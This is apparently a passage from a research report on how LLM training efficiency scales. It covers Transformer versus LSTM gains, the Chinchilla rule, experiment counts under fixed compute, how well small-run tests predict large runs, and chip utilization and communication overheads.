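An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Transformer's success at scale to parallelism. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, although attention adds overhead that outweighs the benefit in a small model. But parallelism shortens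 training time without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so parallelism alone can't explain why the Transformer's line is steeper.

The second change was in how developers divide training compute between model size and amount of text. The compute for a run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger model or train on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule.

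The two rules diverge as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula from the published curves and estimate that switching to the newer rule saves a factor of only 1.2 in compute at 10²⁰ operations but 9.4 at 2 × 10²³. They ran no experiments on this change and assumed the Chinchilla curves were correct.

No one published a correction to Kaplan's error for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests this was because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large runs. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests.

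At 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was already six times better than the LSTM, so researchers running a small test would have chosen it but badly underestimated its eventual advantage. They could easily have missed the benefit of the Chinchilla rule altogether in tests at 10²⁰ operations.

### What this does to the number of experiments

Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results of Gundlach's team as pretraining efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. In the formula N = K · a_e / S, experiment compute K is fixed and efficiency at experiment scale, a_e, grows 1.5-fold a year. If each useful experiment must match a fixed fraction of the frontier run's effective compute, the required amount, S, grows 2.5-fold a year. The number of experiments, N, then falls each year to 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the previous year's number, so a developer that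 started with 900 could run 540 after one year and 324 after two.

Even if useful experiments never had to get larger, their number would grow only 1.5-fold a year. In general, the number is multiplied each year by a_e / a_f^κ, so at these rates it grows only if κ is below 0.44. The rough estimate of 0.78 from Barnett's data was based on equal gains at all scales. Recalculating with separate rates gives a κ of about 0.55, and the number of useful experiments then falls by about 10% a year. With equal gains of threefold a year and a κ of 0.78, it would have grown by 27% a year.

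The fall to 60% depends on measuring experiments in effective compute. On fixed chips, a test with 1% of the frontier run's physical compute uses the same amount as before. But effective compute has grown 2.5-fold for the frontier model and only 1.5-fold for the test model, so restoring the old ratio would take about 1.7% of the physical compute. If small tests mislead because large models have more parameters or run on more chips, the 1% test is as informative as before and the developer can still run 900 of them. If they mislead because more capable models behave differently, each test needs more physical compute and the developer can run fewer.

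A bigger problem is that both rates describe a period when compute was growing. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues used, the compute of frontier models rose 4.2-fold a year. They calculate that at that pace, a modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year without any new invention, because each model would be larger than the last. With a fixed number of chips, that growth would stop. Dividing 2.5 by 1.63 to remove that growth leaves about 1.5, the same as the small-scale rate.

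So the drop to 60% would probably not repeat every year on fixed hardware. Each new scale-dependent discovery would widen the gap between the tests and the frontier model only once. But frontier progress would also be slower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

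### How far the result can be trusted

It is fairly certain that the Transformer's advantage grew within the measured range, but much less certain how large it is at the frontier. Epoch AI objects in a newsletter essay on software progress that the experiments ended five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline figure, or six for the LSTM. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues test this in a later version of their paper by raising and lowering the difference between the two slopes by 25%, while holding the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The estimated gain at the 2023 frontier then ranges from 485 to 35,860. The central estimate is 3,360, compared with 6,930 in the paper's first version.

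The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow because researchers know less about how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. They still can't rule out better settings, and they note that an older optimizer once looked clearly inferior for Transformers but was nearly competitive with the right settings.

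The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but when compared with an ordinary Transformer they show a constant twofold gain, and so no progress over time. Nobody was going to train an LSTM with 10²³ operations in 2025, and without the Transformer, researchers would presumably have kept improving LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same compute. This suggests that part of the large gap between LSTMs and Transformers comes from comparing a current design with an abandoned one.

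Gundlach and colleagues probably understate the role of scale for mixture-of-experts models. They assumed a constant factor of 2, taken from the literature. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage over ordinary Transformers grows as a power of compute and exceeded sevenfold in a model with 17.5 billion parameters.

The experiments also leave out data and everything after pretraining. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent methods and easier to explain by better data. An experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data by combining model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. It scored the models on ten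 fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, close to Cunningham and colleagues' small-scale rate, although that rate came from loss measurements and left out most data improvements.

Gains from better data may shrink with scale, because a large model can absorb bad text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Forethought cites a paper's claim that filtering data helps less as compute increases, until it is best not to filter at all. Gains that shrink in this way would raise a_e more than a_f and partly offset the effect of the Transformer. They would also make small tests misleading, because a filter that did very well in one could be useless in the frontier run.

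Reinforcement learning, by contrast, probably works better on large models than on small ones. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and Forethought cites studies in which small models' performance levels off much lower than that of large ones. But no one has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one Gundlach and colleagues drew for pretraining.

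### Advances that look useless in a small test

Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's coauthors at the University of Chicago, addresses the same concern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) by classifying algorithmic advances. He calls an advance compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and persist or increase in larger ones. A compute-dependent advance does little at small scale, or even hurts, and becomes useful only with a lot of compute. He classifies layer normalization, a form of the stabilizing step described earlier, as compute-independent, and the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs, which hardly mattered for the small models on which its inventors tested it in 2019.

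The Chicago team tried several of these methods on two sizes of a scaled-down GPT-2, the larger with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This fits the classification but doesn't show that those methods become useful at larger scales. The team relied on published results for evidence of large gains. For example, in the original Transformer paper's translation tests, the new model matched older systems that had used 20 to 50 times as much compute.

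The classification is too coarse for counting experiments. It lists the Transformer among the advances that show little benefit at small scale, yet Gundlach and colleagues found it six times better in some of the smallest practical runs. The classification also relies partly on which methods developers used only in their largest models, a choice they may have made for other reasons, such as the engineering effort. One of the three compute-independent methods, FlashAttention, performs the same calculation faster, so any contribution it made to the 3.5 came from speed rather than better learning.

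Josephson also answers Davidson's point that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. He suspects that leading companies relied on tests with dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which are small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Such tests may be large enough to reveal compute-dependent gains. If he is right, the companies needed tests that kept growing, though not near-frontier ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they could keep running tests of the current size and would lose only the ability to find methods that work at scales they couldn't reach anyway.

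### Whether researchers would find different methods on fixed chips

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how badly past progress could mislead. The usual assumption is that capability C, measured on a suitable scale, equals effective compute, with T for training compute:

C = A · T

Researchers can then estimate A by dividing capability by compute. The appendix offers an extreme alternative:

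C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can exploit. Suppose compute, T, is 100. Improving the algorithms from A = 10 to A = 100 raises capability, C, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because C cannot exceed T² on fixed chips. If T then doubles to 200, C rises to 40,000. Efficiency measured as C/T doubles from 100 to 200, even though the algorithms have not changed.

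Experiments gain even less in this model. In a test with one unit of compute, C equals 1 for any A above 1, so raising A from 1 to 100 would make the frontier model with T = 100 a hundred times better but leave the test result unchanged. The real effect of scale is weaker, since tenfold more compute raised the Transformer's advantage 2.4-fold, while in this model it can raise efficiency tenfold.

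Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why fixed hardware might not be so limiting. Researchers may have found methods that favor large scale *because* compute was growing. A company expecting much larger runs has good reason to look for such methods and little reason to perfect small runs. It also has no use for an algorithm that needs more compute than it will have, and no way to check that it works. If chips stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this shift in research toward what is useful under current conditions directed technical change. Gains of that kind would raise a_e at least as fast as a_f, and experiments would need less compute relative to the frontier run.

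There is little evidence for this reply so far. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the nearest thing to a test, because export controls limited its access to chips. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods, including mixture-of-experts, were compute-dependent, so the chip shortage had not pushed the company toward methods for small runs. The shortage was mild, though, since DeepSeek could still train a model close to the frontier.

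Forethought adds that researchers in a freeze would have more than the methods that work at 2017 scales. Each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, but researchers need time to find them. If hardware stopped growing soon after a rapid expansion, many methods suited to the new scale might still be undiscovered. Automated researchers could look for them without more chips, although finding the methods that show no benefit in small runs would take some of the experiments that use the most compute.

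## How well small experiments predict large training runs

Small tests save compute only if researchers can trust them to predict the results of large runs. The multiplier x measures how much smaller than the frontier run a test can be and still be trusted. Small tests can understate the value of a method, as they partly did with the Transformer, or make a useless method look good. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer can catch a false success with a larger test, which takes more compute. A false failure is harder to catch because few people try a method in a large run after it does poorly in a small one.

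### Comparing curves instead of scores

The crudest way to compare two training methods is to train one small model with each and pick the method that gives the lower loss. A better way is to train models of several sizes with each method, fit a power law to each set of results, and compare the two curves at the size the developer plans to build.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) compares optimizers by fitting how loss falls with compute. For each optimizer, the researchers kept only the runs that reached a lower loss than any run using less compute, and fitted a straight line to them on logarithmic axes. They then worked out how much compute each optimizer needed to reach a loss of 2.635. AdamW, the long-standing default, needed 1.55 times as much as Muon, a newer optimizer. Refitting the lines to 500 random resamples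 of the data gave a range of 1.49 to 1.63.

That target was within the range of losses they had fitted. Extrapolating beyond the range is riskier because the curves can cross. Suppose recipe P has a loss of C^(−0.05) and recipe Q a loss of 1.05 · C^(−0.06), where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest test and, for simplicity, enough compute could remove all of the loss:

| Compute | Loss with P | Loss with Q |
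|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 |

In the smallest test, Q needs about 2.3 times as much compute to match P, so anyone comparing single scores would reject Q. The curves cross at about 130 times the compute of that test. At 10,000 times the compute of that test, P needs 2.4 times as much compute to match Q.

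A researcher who ran both recipes at the two smallest sizes could predict where their loss curves cross, because Q's loss goes from 5% above P's to 2.6% above it. But the prediction is very sensitive to noise. If noise made Q's loss in the second run 1% too low, the predicted crossing would be at 30 times the compute of the smallest test, and if it made the loss 1% too high, at about 5,400 times.

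Small errors matter this much because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. Most discoveries yield a smaller compute gain than that. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as writing that frontier companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. At the same exponent, a 1.2-fold gain lowers the loss by only 0.9%. Detecting a gain of that size takes careful measurement, and telling whether it will grow or shrink with scale takes even more.

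### An optimizer that seemed to stop helping

Optimizers are a good test of extrapolation because researchers have compared them at many model sizes. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and similar optimizers treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked these claims by testing AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

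Much of the advantage claimed for other optimizers over AdamW came from badly chosen settings for AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The team therefore tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. After tuning, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much text as the best alternatives to reach the same loss at the smallest model size, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion parameters. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team did not train a model of that size.

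*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) describes the same problem with a variant of Muon. Comparisons that used the same settings for both methods overstated the variant's advantage about tenfold. The small advantage that remained after tuning seemed to grow with model size, but this trend comes from three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

These results could mean that a developer needs large runs to judge an optimizer, or that the researchers scaled up the optimizer's settings incorrectly.

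### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Trying 20 learning rates on the full-size model would take as much compute as 20 frontier runs, while trying them on a model that needs a thousandth of the compute would use 2% as much as a single frontier run. Hyperparameter transfer is a set of rules for converting the small model's best settings into the large model's.

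The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 could carry settings to models orders of magnitude larger. It aims to make each training step change the output of every layer by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Adam-type optimizers change every parameter by roughly the learning rate, and these changes tend to reinforce one another. The layer's output therefore moves by about

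learning rate × width

With the same learning rate, an update changes the output of a layer 4,096 units wide 32 times as much as that of a layer 128 units wide, which can make training unstable. μP makes the learning rate for such layers proportional to 1/width, so the wide layer gets 1/32 of the narrow layer's rate. This rule depends on the optimizer. Muon already rescales its updates, so its learning rate for most layers should stay the same as width grows.

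μP covers only width. A 2025 extension called CompleteP also handles depth, by dividing the output of each block of layers by the number of layers. Qiu and colleagues adapted both rules to Muon and two related optimizers and tested them on models up to 4,096 units wide or 192 layers deep. The rules beat leaving the learning rate unchanged, although for some optimizers the best rate still drifted. They also warn that an earlier study with larger models found that μP can set the learning rate much too high, so anyone changing the width more than tenfold may need to measure a correction.

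Another approach is to fit a curve to the best settings without relying on theory. Wen and colleagues did this with 12 combinations of model size and amount of text, then predicted AdamW's settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 more than the predicted settings did. They did not run such a search for Muon.

In the 2025 benchmark, Wen's team concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning at larger sizes. Not retuning weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly toward zero at every step, may matter. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and also reduced weight decay as the models got wider. With these scaling rules, Muon's advantage stayed near 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead gave Muon the scaling rule that suits AdamW, the advantage fell below 1.1-fold at the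 largest size.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, also points to weight decay. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more text than Muon with Hyperball to reach the same loss, but only about 10% more than ordinary Muon. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, with hand-picked settings, Muon with Hyperball also finished with a lower loss than AdamW. Hyperball also made settings easier to transfer between models of different depths. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for ordinary AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon.

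So the small-run results may have been correct for the recipe tested but still a poor guide to Muon's potential. Developers have used Muon in very large models anyway, including Kimi K2 and, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4. The paper also reports that an approximation inside Muon, chosen in small experiments, stays accurate enough for most layers of much larger models.

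*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the Muon optimizer kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. But each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the gain in training time.

### Data and training methods that change places

A developer choosing training data mostly needs to know which dataset is better, so the small models only have to rank the candidates correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested this with 23 ways of selecting and cleaning text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each dataset and compared the resulting ranking of the datasets with the one from 1-billion-parameter models, whose settings they had tuned for each dataset.

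At a standard learning rate, the small and large models' rankings of the datasets disagreed badly. Even at a fixed model size, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the order of two datasets that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. But when the team trained the small models with about a thirtieth of the usual learning rate, the correlation between the rankings rose above 0.95. Their explanation is that with tiny steps, the result depends mostly on whether the data push the model in a useful direction, while larger steps add effects that depend on the settings. Training this way makes the small models worse but their rankings of datasets more reliable, and it takes no more compute.

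Other data choices, such as how many times to repeat good text when it is scarce, depend on model size itself. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that with Wikipedia text, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 was clearly better in a model with 80 million. A larger model can probably memorize repeated text sooner, so no adjustment to the learning rate would make the same number of repetitions best for both models.

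How small a test can be also depends on how many mistakes the developer will accept. Decision accuracy measures the share of dataset pairs that small models rank in the same order as large ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies it to 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. The smallest models have 4 million parameters and use about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models they stand in for. If they ranked 70% of the pairs correctly (a hypothetical figure), they would get 90 pairs wrong. A developer who accepted that many errors could cut the compute for each test by a factor of about 100,000. The reduction would be much smaller for a developer who needed greater accuracy.

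Rankings can also reverse after pretraining. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of four sizes to solve school mathematics problems. Some imitated sample answers, while others learned from pairs of better and worse answers, using methods that included DPO and SimPO. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Parameters | Before training | Imitation | DPO | SimPO |
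|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of the three methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. A team that had tested only the smaller models would have rejected it. To save memory, Li trained only a small add-on to the largest model's parameters. That could have caused the reversal, but the same shortcut made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

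The reversal is smaller than it looks because the scoring required answers in an exact format. This requirement also explains the drop in scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems under more lenient scoring. At 7 billion, lenient scoring would raise imitation's result by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, putting both between 80% and 81%. Most of SimPO's lead at that size therefore came from formatting, but it no longer trailed imitation by a wide margin, as it had in the smaller models.

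### Predicting reinforcement learning

The curves for reinforcement learning have a different shape. Success rates start low, rise quickly and then level off, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute (elsewhere in this report, A means algorithmic efficiency). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In short runs, a method with a small C_mid and a low ceiling will outperform one with a larger C_mid and a higher ceiling, but it will fall behind in long runs.

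The team found several such cases among published methods. They also found that many popular adjustments changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while a few raised the ceiling. For example, doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The team then combined the best choices to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run.

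This is useful to anyone deciding whether to continue a run, but the extrapolation is short. The prediction used half the compute of the run it predicted, so x was 2. The team used less compute to compare methods, with early tests of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and later ones of up to 16,000, or an x of roughly 6 to 30. Each curve also describes one model trained on one set of problems, so it can't show whether the same method would do best on a larger model.

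Longer extrapolations have worked in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports predicting the performance of game-playing programs over up to a hundredfold increase in compute. The average score per game was too irregular to extrapolate, so the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. These ratings rose smoothly with compute. Predicting language models' performance that far ahead may also require a better measure.

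### Methods that small models cannot test

Some methods need an ability that small models lack. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason through problems would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even if someone had thought of the idea years earlier, they would have needed a larger model to show that it worked.

The training procedure explains why. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues used, the model attempts each of 48 problems 16 times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. If every problem is equally hard, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, so on average it learns from fewer than one of the 48 problems. At a success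 rate of 1%, it learns from about 7, and at 10%, from about 39. If researchers compared two reinforcement learning methods on the weakest of these models, neither method would improve the model much, and the result would provide almost no evidence about which was better.

Easier problems help to some extent, but a developer that wants to study long reasoning or research by AI agents needs a model that can sometimes do it, which sets a minimum size for the experiment. If a method starts to work only at an effective compute of E, the physical compute required is E / a_e, where a_e is the gain in training efficiency at that scale. A tenfold gain therefore lowers a threshold of 10²³ operations to 10²².

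OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that reasons before it answers, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model. According to Epoch AI, it does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A developer with only enough compute to train a model like GPT-3 can now study reasoning, although OpenAI may have used stronger models to help train gpt-oss-20b.

Researchers also don't have to train a new model to reach the threshold for every experiment. They can pretrain one capable model and start hundreds of reinforcement learning experiments from copies of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used less than 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

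If the threshold stays where it is, κ is 0 for these experiments and x grows as fast as a_e. But new thresholds may appear. Once reasoning works, researchers may want to test methods for managing week-long projects, which only the newest models can attempt. If testing the most valuable ideas always requires a model close to the frontier, κ is near 1 for those ideas and more efficient training doesn't make x grow.

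### What would make x grow on fixed chips

Frontier runs have grown so quickly that tests must grow too, or they become a smaller fraction of the frontier run's compute. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a test of fixed size that starts at 1% would equal only 0.05% two years later. If the stock of chips is fixed, the test stays at 1% of the frontier run's physical compute.

Problems caused by physical size would then stop getting worse. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on a talk by the model's developers, describes some of them. OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters of chips and did "a number of very large de-risking runs" beforehand. One fault crashed the run only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, so a short test could easily have missed it. A second run of the same size would still have faults, but the developer would have seen many of them before.

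A developer could also judge its predictions better, because each new frontier run would be as large as the last. Researchers could compare the full-size results with predictions from tests at 1% of that size, and apply what they learned to the next run. They would learn slowly, because a frontier run combines many changes and they could rarely tell which of them helped.

If x, the ratio of a frontier run's compute to an experiment's, stays constant, efficiency gains don't add any near-frontier experiments. In Barnett's data on published ideas, x grew about 1.8-fold a year even though experiments got larger, because frontier runs grew faster. If the number of chips were fixed, the frontier run would not grow, so x could rise only if researchers learned to trust experiments that were smaller in absolute terms. They had little reason to try while chips were getting more plentiful, so the past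 trend doesn't show whether they can.

Better technique could help small runs predict large ones, as it did when Wang's team changed the learning rate. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation from very small runs. They cite the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann as existing successes, but Hoffmann's team had to correct Kaplan's advice on model size. Almost all the public comparisons of methods described here use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier models, so they can't show how large x is for the companies that matter most.

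Smaller discoveries would lower x. One speaker in the *GPT 4.5* notes expects future progress in data efficiency to come from many gains of 10% or 20%. With the scaling exponent of 0.05, a 20% gain in compute efficiency lowers the loss by 0.9% and a 10% gain by 0.5%. Detecting a difference half as large amid the same random variation takes four times as many repeated runs. If typical gains fell from 20% to 10%, each test would need nearly four times as much compute, which would offset almost all of a fourfold gain in a_e.

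## Gains from using the chips better, and their ceiling

The Transformer and Muon reduce the number of operations a model needs to learn the same thing. A developer can also save time by making its chips perform the same operations faster. Researchers can usually trust these *hardware-utilization gains* without a scaling study, because the trained model is the same. But the gains are limited, because no program can make a chip perform more operations per second than its peak.

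### Utilization and the most it can yield

Engineers measure how well a run uses its chips by its model FLOP utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). It is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual definition:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

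Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to predict the next token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to correct the parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Attention adds some more, especially on long texts.

*Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, reports that its model with 3.2 billion parameters processed about 105,000 tokens a second on four H100 chips. At six operations per parameter for each token, that works out to 2.0 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half of the four chips' combined peak of 3.96 × 10¹⁵.

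If a run's utilization is u, using the same chips better can gain at most a factor of 1/u. At 40%, that is 2.5. The table shows this ceiling for Neurograf, for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose utilization *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites, and for Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters that the company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

| Run | Chips | Utilization | Ceiling on further gains |
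|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters | 4 H100s | 12.4% | 8.1× |
| Neurograf, 3.2 billion | 4 H100s | 51.9% | 1.9× |
| Neurograf, 6 billion | 4 H100s | 41.8% | 2.4× |
| Llama 3.1 | H100 clusters | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6× |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 4.8× |
| Beam, later training on long texts | GB300s | 7.7% | 13× |

Nobody gets close to these ceilings. The best run in the table reaches 52%. A developer that went from 40% to 52% would gain a factor of 1.3. Even the full factor of 2.5 equals about ten months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that Barnett uses, and a developer can gain it only once.

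Beam's figure is probably low partly because its chips are newer. A GB300 can do more than twice as many operations a second as an H100, so it is harder to keep supplied with data. Much of the unused capacity may be recoverable, though. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion operations a second per GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3, which is 55% of the peak that Reflection used for Beam. But that was a tuned benchmark of a different model, and some of the speed probably came from lower-precision arithmetic.

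### Where the rest of the time goes

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times. Simpler steps, such as normalization, use each number only once or twice and then write the result back, so they spend most of their time moving data.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) breaks down one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips. The step took about 40 seconds and ran 206,503 kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one piece of the calculation. In the part of the chip that handles the simpler steps, moving data took about 7.4 times as long as arithmetic. Many kernels finished in under 20 millionths of a second, so the fixed time needed to start each one was significant. An ordinary activity monitor can show a chip doing this kind of work as fully busy while its MFU is low.

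Chips also spend time waiting for each other's results, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and developers have to split it across many. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that exchanging parameters and corrections takes 10–15% of the time on 64 chips. If the developer also splits the layers into four groups that work in sequence, like stations on an assembly line, the chips stand idle for another 15–25% of the time while the line fills and empties. Scattering a job around a 512-chip cluster instead of using neighboring machines can make it two to three times slower.

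Failures add a loss that MFU mostly leaves out, because MFU covers only the time when the run is executing steps. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and needed 103 restarts. After a typical failure, training took 9.7 minutes to resume and about another half hour to return to 90% of normal speed. Those slow periods reduced average utilization from 21% to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the final model kept, although the lost time includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% suggests that about 14% of the computation the chips could have done went into the final model.

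Some of this was easy to fix. The engineers relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps with better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. The share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73% to 92%, a 1.26-fold gain without any change to the model.

### Faster kernels and hidden communication

Engineers often speed up a calculation by fusing several kernels into one, so intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to memory and back. FlashAttention does this for attention, and engineers have optimized it so thoroughly that little is left to gain. FlashAttention's fourth version peaks at about 1,600 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's B200 chip. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a replacement that reaches 1,787 trillion, nearly 80% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers.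 But for attention restricted to earlier tokens, as in language models, the new kernel was only 3.1% faster overall.

A faster kernel also saves time only on its own part of the work. If a step takes a share s of the training time and becomes g times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/g)

This is Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of a step that takes 10% of the time makes the run only 5% faster.

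Another approach is to keep the chips calculating while data is in transit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and the results have to travel back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dividing the experts into waves, so that the chips work on one wave while the tokens for the next are on their way. The communication can disappear completely behind the computation if

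C / B ≤ operations needed per byte sent

C is the chip's speed in operations per second and B is the speed of its connection in bytes per second. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 6,144. On Beam's hardware, C/B is about 2,500 between chips in the same rack and 45,000 between racks, so a model like DeepSeek's could hide its communication within a rack but not between racks. Reflection kept Beam's experts within racks during pretraining. The condition also shows why faster arithmetic alone can help less than expected. If the chips became four times as fast with the same connections, C/B within a rack would rise to about 10,000 and communication would become the bottleneck, unless the messages also shrank.

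A single program can prevent communication from overlapping with computation. Reflection found that one normalization kernel took up so much of each chip that the communication programs had no room to run at the same time. Replacing the kernel reduced the time per training step by 10%.

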